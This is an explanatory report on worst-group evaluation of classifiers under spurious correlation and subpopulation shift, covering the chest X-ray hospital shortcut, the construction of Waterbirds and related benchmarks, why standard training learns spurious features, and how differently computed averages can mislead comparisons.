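# Worst-group evaluation under spurious correlation and subpopulation shift

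## What are groups, spurious attributes and subpopulation shift?

Worst-group evaluation is a way of scoring machine-learning classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into a few classes. The usual score is accuracy, the share of all test examples that the classifier gets right. In worst-group evaluation, the tester divides the test examples into groups, computes the accuracy in each and reports the lowest. Researchers do this mainly with datasets in which the right answer tends to appear with something irrelevant, such as a species of bird with a type of background. A classifier can do well on most of such a dataset by relying on the irrelevant feature, but then fail on the examples that don't have the usual pairing.

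### A failure in chest radiography

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Their images came from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network run by Indiana University. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

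Much of the higher figure came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without it. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their patients had pneumonia at different rates.

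The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is a little misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. It detected pneumonia in Indiana about as well as it did within the training hospitals, but it could no longer use differences between those hospitals to raise its score. In a second experiment, which gives clearer evidence, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each of the two training systems and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. With a 5% pneumonia rate at both, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the error bars on its two scores are wide and overlap, but the gap between the internal and Indiana scores under the uneven split is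 well beyond chance.

That was in 2018, but newer models still carry traces of the scanner. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier using the models' internal representations of chest X-rays identified the scanner's manufacturer out of 15 with 85.7% accuracy, and the institution out of 37 with 46.6%. A model can carry this information without using it for a diagnosis. Results at new hospitals are mixed. Every architecture tested in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did well on its own dataset and poorly on others. By contrast, in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), an NIH-trained convolutional network ranked patients nearly as well at Stanford as on NIH data (0.824 against 0.857), and better in Hanoi.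 But the cut-off above which the network reports a finding did not transfer. At Stanford, the share of oedema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

### Labels, attributes and groups

The label, written *y*, is what the classifier should predict, here pneumonia or no pneumonia. Core features are the properties of the input that determine the label, here the signs of disease in the lungs. A spurious attribute, written *a*, is a property, such as the hospital, that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it.

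A group is a combination of a label and an attribute, *g* = (*y*, *a*). Two labels and two hospitals make four groups. The group sizes below come from the counts that Zech and colleagues give for their whole collection.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| **Pneumonia** | 14,515 (9.4%), majority group | 1,353 (0.9%), minority group |
| **No pneumonia** | 27,881 (18.0%), minority group | 110,767 (71.7%), majority group |

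A group is a majority group if its label and attribute are paired in the usual way, and a minority group otherwise. The terms refer only loosely to size. Healthy patients at Mount Sinai outnumber its pneumonia patients almost two to one, yet they form a minority group, because pneumonia is what distinguishes Mount Sinai from NIH. Many researchers avoid this confusion by using "minority group" only for the smallest group. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does so for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or non-blond hair and the attribute is gender. Non-blond women make up 44% of the data, non-blond men 41%, blond women 14%, and blond men, the minority group, 1%.

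The scheme extends to any number of labels and attribute values. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied it to CelebA, to Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with swapped backgrounds, and to MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. In MultiNLI, the classifier decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never". The three labels and two attribute values give six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

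Standard training takes no notice of any of this. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The attribute *a* does not appear in the formula. A group with 0.9% of the examples contributes 0.9% of the terms, and a reduction in loss counts the same whether the model achieves it by recognising the hospital or by using features of the lungs.

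Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make the effect of the attribute explicit. They treat an input as fully described by its core features and its attributes, and use Bayes' theorem to split the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

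The first factor is the evidence from the core features, the second is the evidence from the attribute, and the third is the overall frequency of the label. The table illustrates the second factor if we ignore the lungs for now. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia images but only 27.4% of all images, so learning that an image comes from Mount Sinai multiplies the probability of pneumonia by 3.3, from 10.3% to 34.2%. Learning that it comes from NIH multiplies the probability by about 0.12, to 1.2%. These adjustments are correct on new data with the same mixture of patients, where a classifier that makes them will outperform one that doesn't, but they become errors when the mixture changes.

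### Subpopulation shift and worst-group accuracy

"The mixture" can be taken literally. Let $P_g$ be the distribution of examples within group *g*. The training distribution is then a weighted sum of the group distributions, and the test distribution is a sum of the same distributions with other weights:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_g P_g \qquad\qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_{g} \beta_g P_g$$

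The weights in each sum are non-negative and add up to 1. For the X-rays, the α's are the four percentages in the table. Subpopulation shift means that the β's differ from the α's, but every group in the test data also occurs in the training data.

This definition holds each $P_g$ fixed, so pneumonia patients at Mount Sinai have the same distribution in training and in testing, and only their number changes. It also excludes groups that are absent from training. The Indiana test therefore falls outside it, because the pneumonia training data contained no Indiana images. Predicting well on sources absent from training is a separate task, called domain generalisation. Yang and colleagues use a broader definition, which counts attributes never seen in training as one of four basic kinds of subpopulation shift, along with spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. This report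 uses the narrower one.

The X-ray problem fits the narrower sense when both hospitals appear in training and testing. Yang and colleagues include one such dataset, CXRMultisite. It merges X-rays from a Boston hospital and from Stanford so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from Boston and 90% of the healthy patients come from Stanford. The largest of its four groups holds 88.5% of the training images, and the smallest holds 0.2%.

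To score a classifier *f* on such data, first take its accuracy within each group, and then the minimum:

$$\text{Acc}_g(f) = P_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big(f(x) = y\big) \qquad\qquad \text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \, \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

In practice, $\text{Acc}_g$ is the number of correct answers in the group divided by the number of test examples in it. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CXRMultisite was 50.1%, about the same as random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

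Ordinary test accuracy is the average of the group accuracies weighted by the β's, $\sum_g \beta_g \text{Acc}_g(f)$, so it changes with the mixture even when the classifier stays the same. A rule that predicts "pneumonia" for every Mount Sinai image and "no pneumonia" for every NIH image is right on both majority groups and wrong on both minority groups. Its accuracy is 81.1% with the weights in the table and 50% with equal weights, but its worst-group accuracy is 0 in both cases.

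A low worst-group accuracy does not always come from reliance on the spurious attribute. A rule that always predicts "no pneumonia" ignores the hospital, but it also has a worst-group accuracy of 0, despite scoring 89.7% with the table's weights. The problem in this case is that the disease is rare. Real datasets tend to have both problems, and Yang and colleagues list CXRMultisite under spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance.

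### Who decides what is spurious

The table of X-ray counts shows that hospital and disease are correlated, but correlation is symmetric, so which of the two is the spurious attribute depends on the task. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, the hospital became the label, and a sign of pneumonia in the lungs would then have been the spurious attribute. The choice of attribute also affects the score, because it determines the groups and therefore which group is the worst.

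Formal treatments start from this judgement. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". They formally require predictions to stay the same when a variable *Z* changes and all else is held fixed, but the analyst has to choose *Z*. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. This must mean non-predictive for the task as the researcher understands it, because the attribute does predict the label in the training data.

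Researchers define spurious correlation in several ways. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would not hold on new data. Others were that it was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that it was harmful to people (80), and that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

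A feature can be acceptable by one of these standards but not by another. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays showing a collapsed lung often also show the chest tube used to treat it. Treatment is similar in most hospitals, so a classifier that detects the tube might work well nearly everywhere, which makes the tube an acceptable feature by the first standard. But the tube would be useless as a feature in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis do not have one yet.

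Reasonable people could disagree about whether the background in a bird photo is spurious. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds rests on the assumption that the background is irrelevant to telling water-dwelling from land-dwelling birds. Birdwatchers are taught to use habitat. The Cornell Lab's guide, All About Birds' *Bird ID Skills*, recommends considering it first, to know what to expect, and again at the end as a check. Many sparrows have rusty heads, but one hiding in reeds is probably a Swamp Sparrow and one in pine woods is more likely a Chipping Sparrow. The guide adds that people who only let themselves identify the birds they expect will have a hard time finding rare ones. Water is therefore good evidence for somebody counting the common birds of a marsh, but nearly useless for somebody checking whether a species has strayed from its usual habitat, because using it as evidence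 assumes that the species hasn't.

*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces another benchmark of this type, may offer a middle position. It acknowledges that people use context too, and calls a spurious feature harmful when it is enough by itself to trigger a prediction of a class that isn't in the image. By that standard, a classifier may use reeds in the background to help distinguish two similar sparrow species, but it should not predict a sparrow when the image contains no bird.

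## Why do the datasets contain majority groups in which the label goes with a spurious attribute?

The datasets include majority groups so that a wrong rule does well in training, and minority groups to show whether the classifier has learned that rule. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, so a classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of them correctly. If half of each class appeared on each background, the same classifier would be right only half the time, and ERM would be unlikely to learn it. Such a dataset would be a poor test of new training methods, because they could improve little on standard training.

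Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the imbalance between groups. They cut CelebA's 162,770 training photographs down to 1,387 from each of the four groups, 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on these in the ordinary way reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.9%. Large networks trained on all the photographs scored below 40%, even when training gave each group the same total weight.

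### Building Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made the correlation in Waterbirds themselves. They started from two existing collections. Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) has photographs of birds with the species and a mask marking which pixels belong to the bird, and Places has photographs of scenes. They then took these steps:

1. They labelled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds.
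2. They cut each bird out of its photograph along the mask.
3. They pasted it onto a scene from Places. Water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests.
4. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The remaining 5% of each class went on the other background.
5. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each class on each background.

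Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, list the resulting counts:

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 | 4,795 |
| **Validation** | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 | 1,199 |
| **Test** | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 | 5,794 |

The even split in the last two rows allows a more precise measurement of accuracy on the small groups. The test set has 1,284 waterbirds. With the training proportions, about 64 of them would be on land, and one mistake would change that group's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The even split puts 642 on land, so one mistake changes it by 0.16 points. In the validation set, which researchers use to choose hyperparameters, the training proportions would leave about 13 waterbirds on land.

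Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that this even split makes choosing hyperparameters easier than it would be in practice. Someone with a real application would probably set aside part of the skewed training data for validation, and choosing hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy would then be harder and noisier. Because a plain average over the evenly split test set doesn't reflect the training mixture, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data when they report an average.

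The split is even only within each class. Landbirds still outnumber waterbirds by about 3.5 to 1 in all three sets. Waterbirds on land are therefore rare in training because they belong to the smaller class and have a background that is unusual for that class.

### Correlations in existing data

In the other three common datasets, researchers noticed the correlation in existing data and chose the groups to expose it. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives the training counts below. Each percentage is a share of the examples with the same attribute value.

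| Dataset and attribute | Label | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA**: the person is a woman | Blond | 22,880 (24.2%) | 1,387 (2.0%) |
| | Not blond | 71,629 (75.8%) | 66,874 (98.0%) |
| **MultiNLI**: the second sentence has a negation word | Contradiction | 11,158 (76.1%) | 57,498 (30.0%) |
| | Entailment | 1,521 (10.4%) | 67,376 (35.2%) |
| | Neutral | 1,992 (13.6%) | 66,630 (34.8%) |
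| **CivilComments**: the comment mentions a listed identity | Toxic | 17,784 (16.4%) | 12,731 (7.9%) |
| | Not toxic | 90,337 (83.6%) | 148,186 (92.1%) |

The spurious attribute is much less useful in these datasets than in Waterbirds. In CelebA, a rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would correctly label about 55% of the training photographs, while calling everybody "not blond" would correctly label about 85%. Gender helps only in combination with other evidence. For example, if someone's hair could be light brown or dark blond, "blond" is a more reasonable guess in this dataset for a woman than for a man. The correlation is also one-sided, as Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*. Women make up 94% of the blond people, but the people who aren't blond are split almost evenly between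 women and men.

The correlation in MultiNLI comes from how the data was collected. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and they often used a negation when they had to contradict the first. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one of the four words that Sagawa and colleagues count as negation ("nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing"), but predicting contradiction for those pairs is right about three times in four. The official test labels are not public, and the online leaderboard doesn't report group accuracies, so Sagawa and colleagues pooled the public data and split it again, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The usual split leaves only about 5% each for validation and testing, which would be too little for the rare groups.

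CivilComments is a collection of comments on online articles, each rated for toxicity. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included a version with about 448,000 comments in *WILDS*, a set of ten benchmarks based on shifts that occur in real applications. The attributes are mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. The table merges them into one attribute, but the score uses 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and label. These groups overlap, so the comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?", which raters judged not to be toxic, belongs to two of them. Comments that mention none of the identities belong to no group.

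A classifier trained on CivilComments may treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) reports group accuracies for ERM that partly support this concern. The classifier correctly classified 96.3% of the non-toxic comments that mention Christians but only 74.6% of those that mention Black people. However, its worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians, at 57.4%. It was less accurate on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones for seven of the eight identities, and equally accurate on both for the eighth (Black). Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, which probably explains much of the low worst-group accuracy.

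With more than two labels or several attributes, it also becomes unclear which groups count as majority or minority groups. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues divide the groups this way for Waterbirds and CelebA but not for the two text datasets.

### What standard training does on them

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI. Both started from pretrained weights. Trained by ERM until they fitted the data, the networks had these accuracies:

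| | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| **CelebA** | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| **MultiNLI** | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The design is meant to produce the gap between the last two columns. The first column shows that the networks did learn to classify the minority examples in training. The Waterbirds network correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but in some way that did not generalize to new images.

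The correlation makes it possible for ERM to fail badly on the worst group, but how badly it fails depends on the details of training. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after a single pass through Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. When they trained for longer with a strong penalty on large weights, it was 21.3%. The average accuracy stayed above 93% both times. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters for ERM and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for that data. They reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, but only 67.6% on MultiNLI. Comparing a carefully tuned new method with the 60.0% in the table is therefore misleading.

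### Why networks take the shortcut

As with the hospitals in the X-ray data, relying on a spurious attribute helps a model as long as the mixture of groups stays the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression models, where relying on the spurious feature can, up to a point, lower a model's test loss on data like its training data.

A rule that used the bird could be right about the minority groups too. One reason a network might not learn the core features needed for such a rule is that networks tend to learn the spurious attribute first. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. Features that vary little from image to image are easier to learn, and a network picks them up in the early passes through the data.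 Once it has learned such a feature, it classifies most of each class correctly. Those examples then have a low loss and contribute little to further changes in the weights, so training does little to teach the network what the classes really look like. The Waterbirds network whose training stopped after one pass fits this account. Its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, while a rule that used only the background would have scored 95% and 0%.

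Joshi and colleagues also built two versions of a dataset. Networks learn the spurious feature quickly in the first version and more slowly in the second, but in both they learn it before the core features. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 21.9% on the first version and 29.3% on the second, and its average accuracy was about 96% on both. So whether the network learns the spurious feature before the core features seems to matter more than how long before.

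A toy example from Idrissi and colleagues shows that this can happen even when the core feature is sufficient by itself. Each input consists of a core feature, a spurious feature and 1,200 random numbers. The core feature alone predicts the label with an error rate of about one in a hundred billion, but the spurious feature is on a scale four times as large, which makes it faster to learn. Instead of relying on the core feature, a model trained with ERM used the spurious feature for the majority examples and the random numbers to memorize the rest.

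This second step, memorising the exceptions, requires a model with enough capacity. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested models of different sizes. They gave each group the same total weight in the loss, because plain ERM did badly on the worst group at every size. On CelebA, their smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As the network got wider, the training error fell to zero, but the worst-group test error rose to over 60%. On Waterbirds, the best of the smaller models had a worst-group test error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data did better than 42.4%. Average error fell with size on both datasets.

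One explanation is that a large model can fit the training data in many ways, and it tends towards the one that requires memorising the fewest examples. A small model can't memorise the minority examples, so it needs a rule that works for them.

One of their simulations has 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups. The spurious features identify the attribute almost without error, so a rule based on them misclassifies the 300 minority examples, and a model that uses it has to memorise those. The core features are much noisier. Based on the simulation's settings, even the best rule using them would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or about 480. The spurious rule needs less memorisation, and large models did use it. Their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. If all groups are the same size, the spurious rule misclassifies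 about 1,500 examples and the core rule still about 480. In that case, the large models had a lower worst-group error than any small one.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues also prove a version of this for a linear classifier with weights *w*. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number of noise features. With enough noise features, the noise in any two examples is almost perpendicular. The classifier can therefore fit a single example by adding a multiple of that example's noise to *w*, with almost no effect on its other predictions. This is memorisation in a precise sense, and every memorised example makes *w* longer. When training runs to convergence, it selects (up to scale) the shortest *w* that classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1:

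$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i \,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for all } i$$

Let *n* be the number of training examples, $n_{\min}$ the number in the minority groups, $\sigma^2$ the size of the noise, and $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \gamma_3$ positive constants. There is a solution that ignores the core feature and satisfies the first bound below, while all solutions that ignore the spurious feature satisfy the second:

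$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2 \, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2} \qquad\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3 \, n}{\sigma^2}$$

A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the minority examples, so the norm of its weight vector *w* grows with their number, $n_{\min}$. A model that relies on the core feature has to memorise the examples which that noisy feature misclassifies. These are a constant fraction of every group, so the norm grows with the total number of examples, *n*. If $n_{\min}$ is small enough compared with *n*, the solution with the smallest norm relies on the spurious feature. Its worst-group error is then at least 2/3, while a model without noise features can stay below 1/4. Giving the minority groups more weight doesn't help, since the large model ends up with the same *w* whatever the weights.

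The theorem covers only linear models and requires at least 99.95% of the examples to be in the majority groups, far more than in Waterbirds. The experiments are better evidence that something similar happens in real networks when the majority groups make up 95% of the examples. The two accounts of shortcut learning also give different causes. In the toy example the core feature is reliable but slow to learn, while in the simulation it is as easy to learn as the spurious feature but noisier. Either cause is enough to produce the failure, and both could apply to birds and backgrounds.

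### Weaker and complete correlations

The 95% in Waterbirds was a choice, and Ghaznavi and colleagues tested what happens with others. They made six versions each of Waterbirds and CelebA with different strengths of correlation. On each they trained a ResNet-50 by ERM, and they also tried deep feature reweighting (DFR), which uses group labels to retrain the last layer of the network on balanced data. The worst-group accuracies were:

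| Strength of correlation | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds**, ERM | 84.4 | 83.4 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 48.7 | 30.3 |
| **Waterbirds**, DFR | 91.6 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| **CelebA**, ERM | 62.2 | 62.2 | 61.1 | 57.2 | 45.6 | 40.0 |
| **CelebA**, DFR | 74.5 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 76.1 | 80.6 | 74.4 |

On Waterbirds, DFR is only 4 to 7 points ahead of ERM at the two weakest correlations but 35 points ahead at 99%. With a weak correlation, telling a good method from a mediocre one would take a large test set and several runs. On CelebA, ERM does poorly even at 70%, so something besides the strength of the correlation must be hurting performance on the worst group. One possible cause is wrong labels, which Ghaznavi and colleagues noticed in the dataset.

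When the correlation is 100%, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, so "waterbird" and "water background" pick out the same images. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. Suppose that the task is to classify the background instead of the bird. The images and their 0/1 labels stay the same, but the background is now the core feature and the bird is the spurious one. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two tasks, so no method can tell from that data alone which rule is right. Two of the four groups are also missing from training, which puts this case outside subpopulation shift in the narrow sense.

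Methods that rely on group labels lose most of their advantage here, because there are no minority examples for them to emphasise. In the experiments of Liu, Liu and colleagues, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 64.9% on ordinary Waterbirds to 46.4% on the version with complete correlation, Waterbirds-100%. Group DRO, which trains on the loss of the worst group, fell from 87.2% to 56.5%, and DFR fell from 89.7% to 48.2%. (DFR's 83.3% in the table above is not a counterexample: Ghaznavi and colleagues retrained the last layer on data with a 95% correlation, which did contain minority examples.)

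To do better, a method needs information from another source. Liu, Liu and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the parts of each image that correspond to the word "bird", and reached 79.7%. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) reports 86.3% using a few example pairs that indicate which differences the classifier should ignore. It also uses a reversed version of the dataset, in which the background is the label. The training images are the same, so a method can succeed on both versions only if someone specifies the task.

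### Are pasted birds too artificial?

The images in Waterbirds are synthetic, so results on them may not reflect real failures. Koh and colleagues argue that synthetic shifts generally don't reflect the shifts likely to arise in use, and that robustness to one kind of shift need not transfer to another. They cite a training method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

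The pasting also introduces errors. Some background photographs already contain birds, so a landbird may end up on a lake with ducks, which makes the right label unclear. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) therefore regenerated the dataset without such backgrounds. Chakraborty and colleagues found people and other birds in some of the images that their method got wrong.

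Artificial data is useful because it allows controlled experiments. Koh and colleagues accept this, and offer WILDS to complement such datasets, not replace them. Because the birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds are separate, researchers can change one and keep the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds and trained and tested ERM on the birds alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 64.9% on the full images. This suggests that the backgrounds account for about 21 points of ERM's errors on the worst group, and that most of the remaining 14 come from birds that are hard to classify regardless of background. The 85.6% figure is a more sensible standard of comparison than 100%, though it is not a strict ceiling, since a few methods scored slightly higher on the full images.

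No equivalent experiment is possible with the original CelebA photographs, because nobody can remove a person's gender from a picture and leave the hair as it was. Blond men may also differ from the other groups in ways unrelated to the correlation, such as having wrong labels more often. Ghaznavi and colleagues could vary the correlation in CelebA only by choosing which photographs to use. The official test set has 180 blond men, and researchers can't produce more of them the way they can paste more waterbirds onto forests.

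## Why is accuracy on the worst group reported instead of the average?

A classifier for Waterbirds that looks only at the background is right about every image in the two majority groups and wrong about every image in the two minority groups. Its score depends on how one counts:

| Score | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with the training proportions | 95.0% |
| Accuracy on the balanced test set | 50.0% |
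| Worst-group accuracy | 0.0% |

The 95.0% is a fair estimate of how often the classifier would be right on new images with the same mixture of groups, but it is little evidence of what the classifier has learned. The network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM had learned something about birds, as its worst-group accuracy of 60.0% shows, yet it scored only 2.3 points higher on the same mixture.

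The 50.0% accuracy on the balanced test set indicates a problem but doesn't identify it, because a classifier that guesses at random would also score about 50%. Random guessing would give a worst-group accuracy of about 50% too, so worst-group accuracy distinguishes it from a consistent mistake.

### The worst case over all mixtures

There is also a formal reason to look at the worst group. Suppose that the tester knows which groups will occur in use, but not in what proportions. As before, let $\beta_g$ be the share of group *g* in the test data, and let $L_g(f)$ be the expected loss of classifier *f* on that group. The expected loss on the whole mixture is then a weighted sum, and it has a simple upper bound:

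$$\sum_g \beta_g L_g(f) \;\le\; \sum_g \beta_g \max_h L_h(f) \;=\; \max_h L_h(f)$$

The first step replaces each group's loss with the largest one, which can only increase the sum. The second step uses the fact that the shares add up to 1. The loss reaches this bound when the test data consist entirely of the worst group, so no mixture is worse than that single group. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the same argument gives:

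$$\min_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g \,\text{Acc}_g(f) \;=\; \min_g \text{Acc}_g(f) \;=\; \text{WGA}(f)$$

A worst-group accuracy of 60% therefore guarantees at least 60% accuracy on every mixture of these groups, ignoring sampling error in the 60%. Average accuracy on one mixture gives no such guarantee for other mixtures, since the background-only classifier scores 95.0% on one and 0% on another.

The guarantee holds only if the mix of examples within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably.

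A model can also be trained to handle more than mixtures of known groups. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, assume that group membership is unknown. They train against every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, and choose the distance so that it covers any group above a minimum size. Sagawa and colleagues object that training against such a broad set can make a model too pessimistic, because some of the distributions are implausible. They use known groups to keep the set of possible test distributions realistic.

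Mixtures of named groups include odd cases, such as a test set of only waterbirds in forests. If a tester can rule out such extremes, the worst case is milder. For example, if no group will make up more than half of the data, the worst mixture is an even split between the two groups with the lowest accuracy. More generally, if no group's share can exceed 1/*M*, the guaranteed accuracy is the mean of the *M* lowest group accuracies.

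### Four scores for one classifier

Most papers report an average beside the worst group, but they do not all compute it in the same way. The group accuracies in this table are invented, while the weights come from the real group sizes in Waterbirds:

| | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy (invented)** | 99% | 78% | 60% | 95% | |
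| **Weights:** training-weighted average | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | **96.9%** |
| **Weights:** raw test average | 38.9% | 38.9% | 11.1% | 11.1% | **86.1%** |
| **Weights:** unweighted group mean | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | **83.0%** |
| **Weights:** worst group | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | **60.0%** |

The scores also differ in how much they rise when accuracy on the worst group improves. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else. The training-weighted average rises by less than 0.4 points, the raw test average by 3.3 and the group mean by 7.5. Worst-group accuracy rises by 18 points, to 78%, which is the accuracy on landbirds on water, now the worst group.

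In papers on Waterbirds, "average accuracy" usually means the first of these, the training-weighted average. Sagawa and colleagues use it because the test set is balanced, and the weighting lets them estimate a classifier's accuracy without distribution shift. CelebA and MultiNLI don't need this correction because their test data have roughly the same mixture of groups as their training data. Papers were still using the training-weighted average for Waterbirds in 2025, for example *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

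Others define the average differently. Yang and colleagues average over all test examples, which on Waterbirds gives the raw test average, and report the unweighted group mean separately as "adjusted accuracy". *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses an unweighted mean of four groups as its main average. For datasets with several attributes, its "worst" score is the lowest of the four group accuracies for each attribute, averaged across attributes, so some groups may have lower accuracy than the reported score.

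Somebody who took 86.1% from one paper and 96.9% from another would conclude that the second classifier was almost 11 points more accurate, although in the example they are the same classifier. This is a practical risk because authors often copy results from earlier papers. Kim, Lim and Song (2022), in *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, compare 11 methods on Waterbirds and take the figures for nine of them from two earlier papers. The averages in such a table are comparable only if everyone used the same weights. Worst-group accuracy doesn't have this problem, since the minimum does not depend on the weights.

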